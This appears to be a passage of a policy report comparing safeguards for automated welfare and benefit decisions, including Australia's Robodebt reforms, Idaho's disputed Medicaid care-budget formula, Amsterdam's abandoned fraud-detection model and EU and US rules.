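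As of December 2026, neither duty applies to benefit systems. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). It moved the main obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

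The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025. It includes scores that lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. An agency that penalised benefit claimants for unrelated behaviour might break this rule, but ordinary fraud checks on relevant income records almost certainly would not. For most repurposed benefit systems, people in the EU must still rely on data protection and human rights law.

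### US federal rules on high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements.

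These rules could help preserve the override and give people a way to contest an inference. Their strongest feature is the duty to stop, which many impact assessment schemes lack. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer works for the agency that wants the waiver, but must report it to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary.

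The memorandum would probably not have prevented ICE from removing the option to recommend release. Its definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only human-defined rules, and ICE could also argue that an officer's judgment, rather than the score, was the principal basis for each decision. It binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Michigan's unemployment office or a private insurer. A president can also withdraw or rewrite it without Congress, and in the ICE case the pressure came from the president.

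### Published rules and an auditing body

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the Australian government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions (Recommendation 17.1). Under this framework, agencies would tell people in plain language when they use automation, give them a clear path to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias (Recommendation 17.2).

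Publishing the rules makes it harder to change a threshold or calculation unnoticed. If Human Services had published Robodebt's rules in 2015, welfare lawyers could have seen that the computer would average people's income by default. Publication is less useful when a formula is complex, as the Ombudsman's 2026 findings on aged care illustrate. It also does not show why officials chose a particular weight.

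People need to know how an agency calculated their debt or care budget to find mistakes in it. Governments object that fraudsters will exploit published rules, which is a poor reason to hide these calculations but a reasonable concern about the indicators an agency uses to select cases for checking. An auditor could still examine those indicators in confidence.

Australia accepted both recommendations but committed only to considering a law and an auditing body. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the government had still not committed to introducing transparency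 or safeguards.

That month the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to put both recommendations into law. It would require risk assessments and explanations, and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX records no stage after the second reading on 7 September, the day Chaney introduced the bill. A private member's bill has little chance of passing without government support.

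The voluntary approach has produced little openness. iTnews reports that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automate decisions, and none had published guidelines or policies on it. A government bill on disability support would allow computers to make decisions that involve discretion or judgement, which it calls "evaluative determinations". Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that these decisions would be harder to review.

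An auditing body would need direct access to systems and data, because the Ombudsman relied on officials' explanations of Robodebt and was misled. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists avoided exposing personal records by designing tests that the city ran on its own data, returning only totals. This still required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. A public auditor with legal powers could run the tests itself.

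### Overrides, human contact and appeals

An override protects people only if staff can use it without risking their jobs or their employer's contract. It also needs to be broad enough to cover ordinary mistakes. In a statement on her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP criticised the government's concession on aged care because it would apply only to results that were "clearly incorrect". Support set somewhat too low might never meet that test. Her bill would require human oversight and an override for all high-risk government decisions.

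Staff can also override a system to treat people more harshly, as ICE supervisors did when they detained people whom the tool would have released. An agency can discourage this by publishing how often staff override the system in each direction. Those figures would also show whether staff constantly have to correct the tool.

Human contact mainly helps when the burden of proof has been shifted onto claimants. A clerk who can phone a claimant may learn in two minutes that a job ended in December. The Royal Commission recommended more face-to-face support and more social workers. The Australian Government accepted both recommendations only in principle, and in November 2024 it still listed them as ongoing. Personal contact is one of the easiest safeguards to lose when budgets fall, because an agency can cut it without changing any rule.

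Recommendation 18.1 depends less on sympathetic staff. The agency could not collect a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allowed it to. The agency would then have a reason to resolve the dispute, and the person would not have to pay first and argue later. Recommendation 18.2 would restore a six-year limit on debt recovery, which would at least reduce demands for very old payslips. Recommendation 18.1 was also still "ongoing" in November 2024.

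Appeals can protect people who never appeal, but only if the results change the system. Australia replaced its appeals tribunal in October 2024. Members of the new tribunal must identify and report systemic problems, and the tribunal publishes significant decisions, according to the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* (2024). This should make it harder for an agency to lose cases without publicity and continue the same practice, as the Department of Human Services did with Robodebt.

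But a report from a tribunal member does not oblige an agency to stop. A stronger rule would require the agency, within a fixed time, either to appeal against a ruling on its method or to suspend the method for everyone. Even this safeguard depends on judges being willing to question harsh rules, and for years the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes was unwilling to do so.

### Idaho's secret care budget formula

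*K.W. v. Armstrong* is the best example of a court forcing a state to disclose how its system rations care. The case concerns an Idaho programme that helps about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community. The programme is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes. An assessor records each person's needs, and the state's software turns the answers into an annual budget. One calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for the person's age, added $8,881.87 for their living situation, and then adjusted the total for their other answers.

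In 2011 Idaho notified people that it was reducing their budgets. The original complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, alleged unexplained cuts of up to 42% under a secret method. The court blocked the reductions until the state properly explained them and made documents available, and later extended this protection to everyone in the programme. The injunction would restore over $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs (*Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*).

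The lawsuit also revealed how the state had built the formula. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), officials began with 3,512 records but could use only 733, about a fifth. One faulty record gave a person's budget as $24 million. The state's staff estimated that the formula gave 10–15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people, too little. They had never checked how many people actually received inadequate budgets.

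The state answered that the average participant spent less than their budget. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that this did not help the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small. Before the state abolished a form of human review, reviewers had increased 62% of the budgets they examined. Those cases may not have been typical, but with a rate that high, the state should have investigated the formula before removing the review.

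Appeals offered little protection. Managers could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which no written rule defined, and they did not explain their refusals. Hearing officers had no power to change a budget. A few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but people could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing because the state was protecting the publisher's copyright. Many participants could not have prepared an appeal alone, and 859 had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them.

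Winmill ruled in 2016 that the unreliable formula and the weak appeals process violated the constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to write clear standards, give reasons, make the scoring booklet available, find a suitable helper for everyone who appealed, and prepare a plan to improve and regularly test the formula. The state now pays for trained helpers and lets people request their full assessment, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

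Replacing the formula was much harder. The two sides settled in 2016, hoping to have a new system within about two years, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. The state chose a new assessment that 20 other states used, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The assessment's publisher refused to release the manual to participants. Winmill ruled that making budget decisions while hiding the manual "defies logic", as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

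In the March 2025 *Memorandum Decision & Order* of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, Winmill found the state in contempt for delaying the project without asking the court. But he rejected the accusation that it had recklessly chosen a secret tool. The plaintiffs' lawyers had sat on the group that evaluated the tool, and nobody had thought to ask about the manual. He added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise such complex settlements. In September 2025, the state was still choosing a replacement.

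The court was therefore effective at stopping cuts and forcing disclosure, but not at producing a better formula. While the old formula is in use, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011. This protection does not depend on the state admitting that the formula is wrong, but it is weaker for people whose needs are growing than for those whose needs are stable.

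It also did not remove the pressure to save money. In 2026 Idaho's legislature cut payments to companies that provide supported living by $21.8 million. According to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026), some lawmakers said that earlier increases had been meant partly for the new budget system, which never arrived, and that the rates would remain 33% higher than four years before. People can keep their full budgets and still lose care if no company will provide it at the reduced rates. One provider warned that further cuts would probably force it to close.

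### Amsterdam's abandoned fraud model

Amsterdam stopped a system because its own tests went badly, which governments rarely do. The city developed a machine learning model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. It wanted the model to do better than its staff, reduce the number of people investigated, find problems in a higher share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 pieces of information and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection.

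Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, since a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. When the true share of problem cases differs between groups, reducing the gap on one of these measures can widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

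To do this, it changed how much weight the model gave to past cases. For example, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had needed investigation and more to those whose cases had not. In tests on earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

The city then used the revised model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It increased the number of investigations and found problems at about the same rate as the old process. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project.

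An account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund emphasises that the city followed recommended practices, spent heavily, and still failed to make the model fair and effective. That is good evidence against the assumption that a careful developer can remove bias before launch, but three months of results from one city cannot show that every such model will fail.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected one fault, a threshold that was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold would have reduced needless investigations, but it would not obviously have explained why the bias changed direction.

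It is also unclear whether the model was less fair than the city's staff. The old process was biased too, and wrongly investigated women more often than men. The city had said on the Dutch Algorithm Register that, in its earlier analysis, the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process did. But the model replaced that process entirely during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. If the city had still assigned a random sample of applications to staff, the results would have been much more informative.

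The pilot worked as a safeguard because the city had set goals that the model could fail to meet, and it accepted the result. One goal was fewer investigations, so a large number of flags counted against the model. Robodebt's pilot also produced bad results, but the government had already promised the savings. To bind a less willing institution, parliament or a finance ministry could withhold money for the full programme until an independent body confirmed that the pilot had met the agreed standards.

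### What safeguards cost

Safeguards use up staff time and let some fraudsters keep the money. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, a system flags 1,800 who were overpaid by $1,000 each and 9,800 who owe nothing. If the agency must now prove each debt and fails to do so for a fifth of the people who were overpaid, it loses $360,000 it was owed and about a year of one clerk's time for the phone calls. But it no longer collects $4.9 million from people who owe nothing.

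A budget that counts only receipts would show this as a loss of more than $5 million. The objection therefore looks strongest when false debts are counted as income.

The Australian reforms cost far less than the scandal that prompted them. The *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* set aside A$22.1 million over four years and A$4.8 million a year after that, while Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. This comparison is somewhat too favourable to the safeguards, because the government also announced much larger sums for front-line services, and nobody can be sure that the reforms will prevent another scandal. Some safeguards may save money. Winmill expected written standards in Idaho to make hearings quicker and offset at least part of the cost of drafting them.

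Fraud is a more serious objection when an agency removes checks altogether, as Michigan did in 2020. But an agency can protect public money from impostors by verifying a new applicant's identity before the first payment. A requirement to prove a debt before collecting it can still protect people the agency has already paid. Early checks can delay payment, and a family with no savings may be unable to wait, so the agency needs enough staff to complete them quickly.

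When care is rationed, a safeguard for some people can take money from others who need care. If Idaho keeps every budget at its highest past level, it keeps paying some people more than they now need. When the plaintiffs asked for further changes, the state argued that these could lead to waiting lists and spending limits. Winmill rejected the changes in 2025, mainly because they would have delayed the new system. This is a good reason to treat a freeze as temporary, though Idaho's has lasted over a decade.

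### Safeguards that do not depend on goodwill

Many of these protections leave the important choice to the institution under pressure. A department decides whether to seek legal advice, a European agency will decide whether its rights assessment is out of date, and an American agency can grant itself a waiver. Amsterdam could have ignored the results of its pilot. Such measures give officials who already want to behave well a reason to object, but they do little to restrain other officials.

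The stronger safeguards let someone outside the institution act and oblige the institution to respond. A court can order the institution to keep paying while a case continues, as in Idaho, or forbid a use of data, as with SyRI. A rule that suspends debt collection during a dispute would give an individual similar protection without a lawsuit. A right to see the full calculation helps people use these powers, and an auditor with its own access to the data can find errors that no single claimant could detect. A law that sends recovered money to the treasury works without an outside complaint, but it removes only one of the incentives.

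People also need a way to pay for a lawyer. In 2016 Winmill ordered Idaho to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years of work. Without fee awards like this, few people living on disability benefits could have kept such a case going. Damages can add pressure on an agency, as in *Bauserman*, but they usually arrive long after the harm.

A legislature can change most ordinary laws when they become inconvenient. The SyRI and Idaho judgments were harder to avoid because the judges relied on a human rights treaty and a constitution. Australia has no national bill of rights, so an older person who challenges an aged care decision there would have to rely mainly on ordinary administrative law. A court would largely ask whether officials had followed rules that the government wrote.
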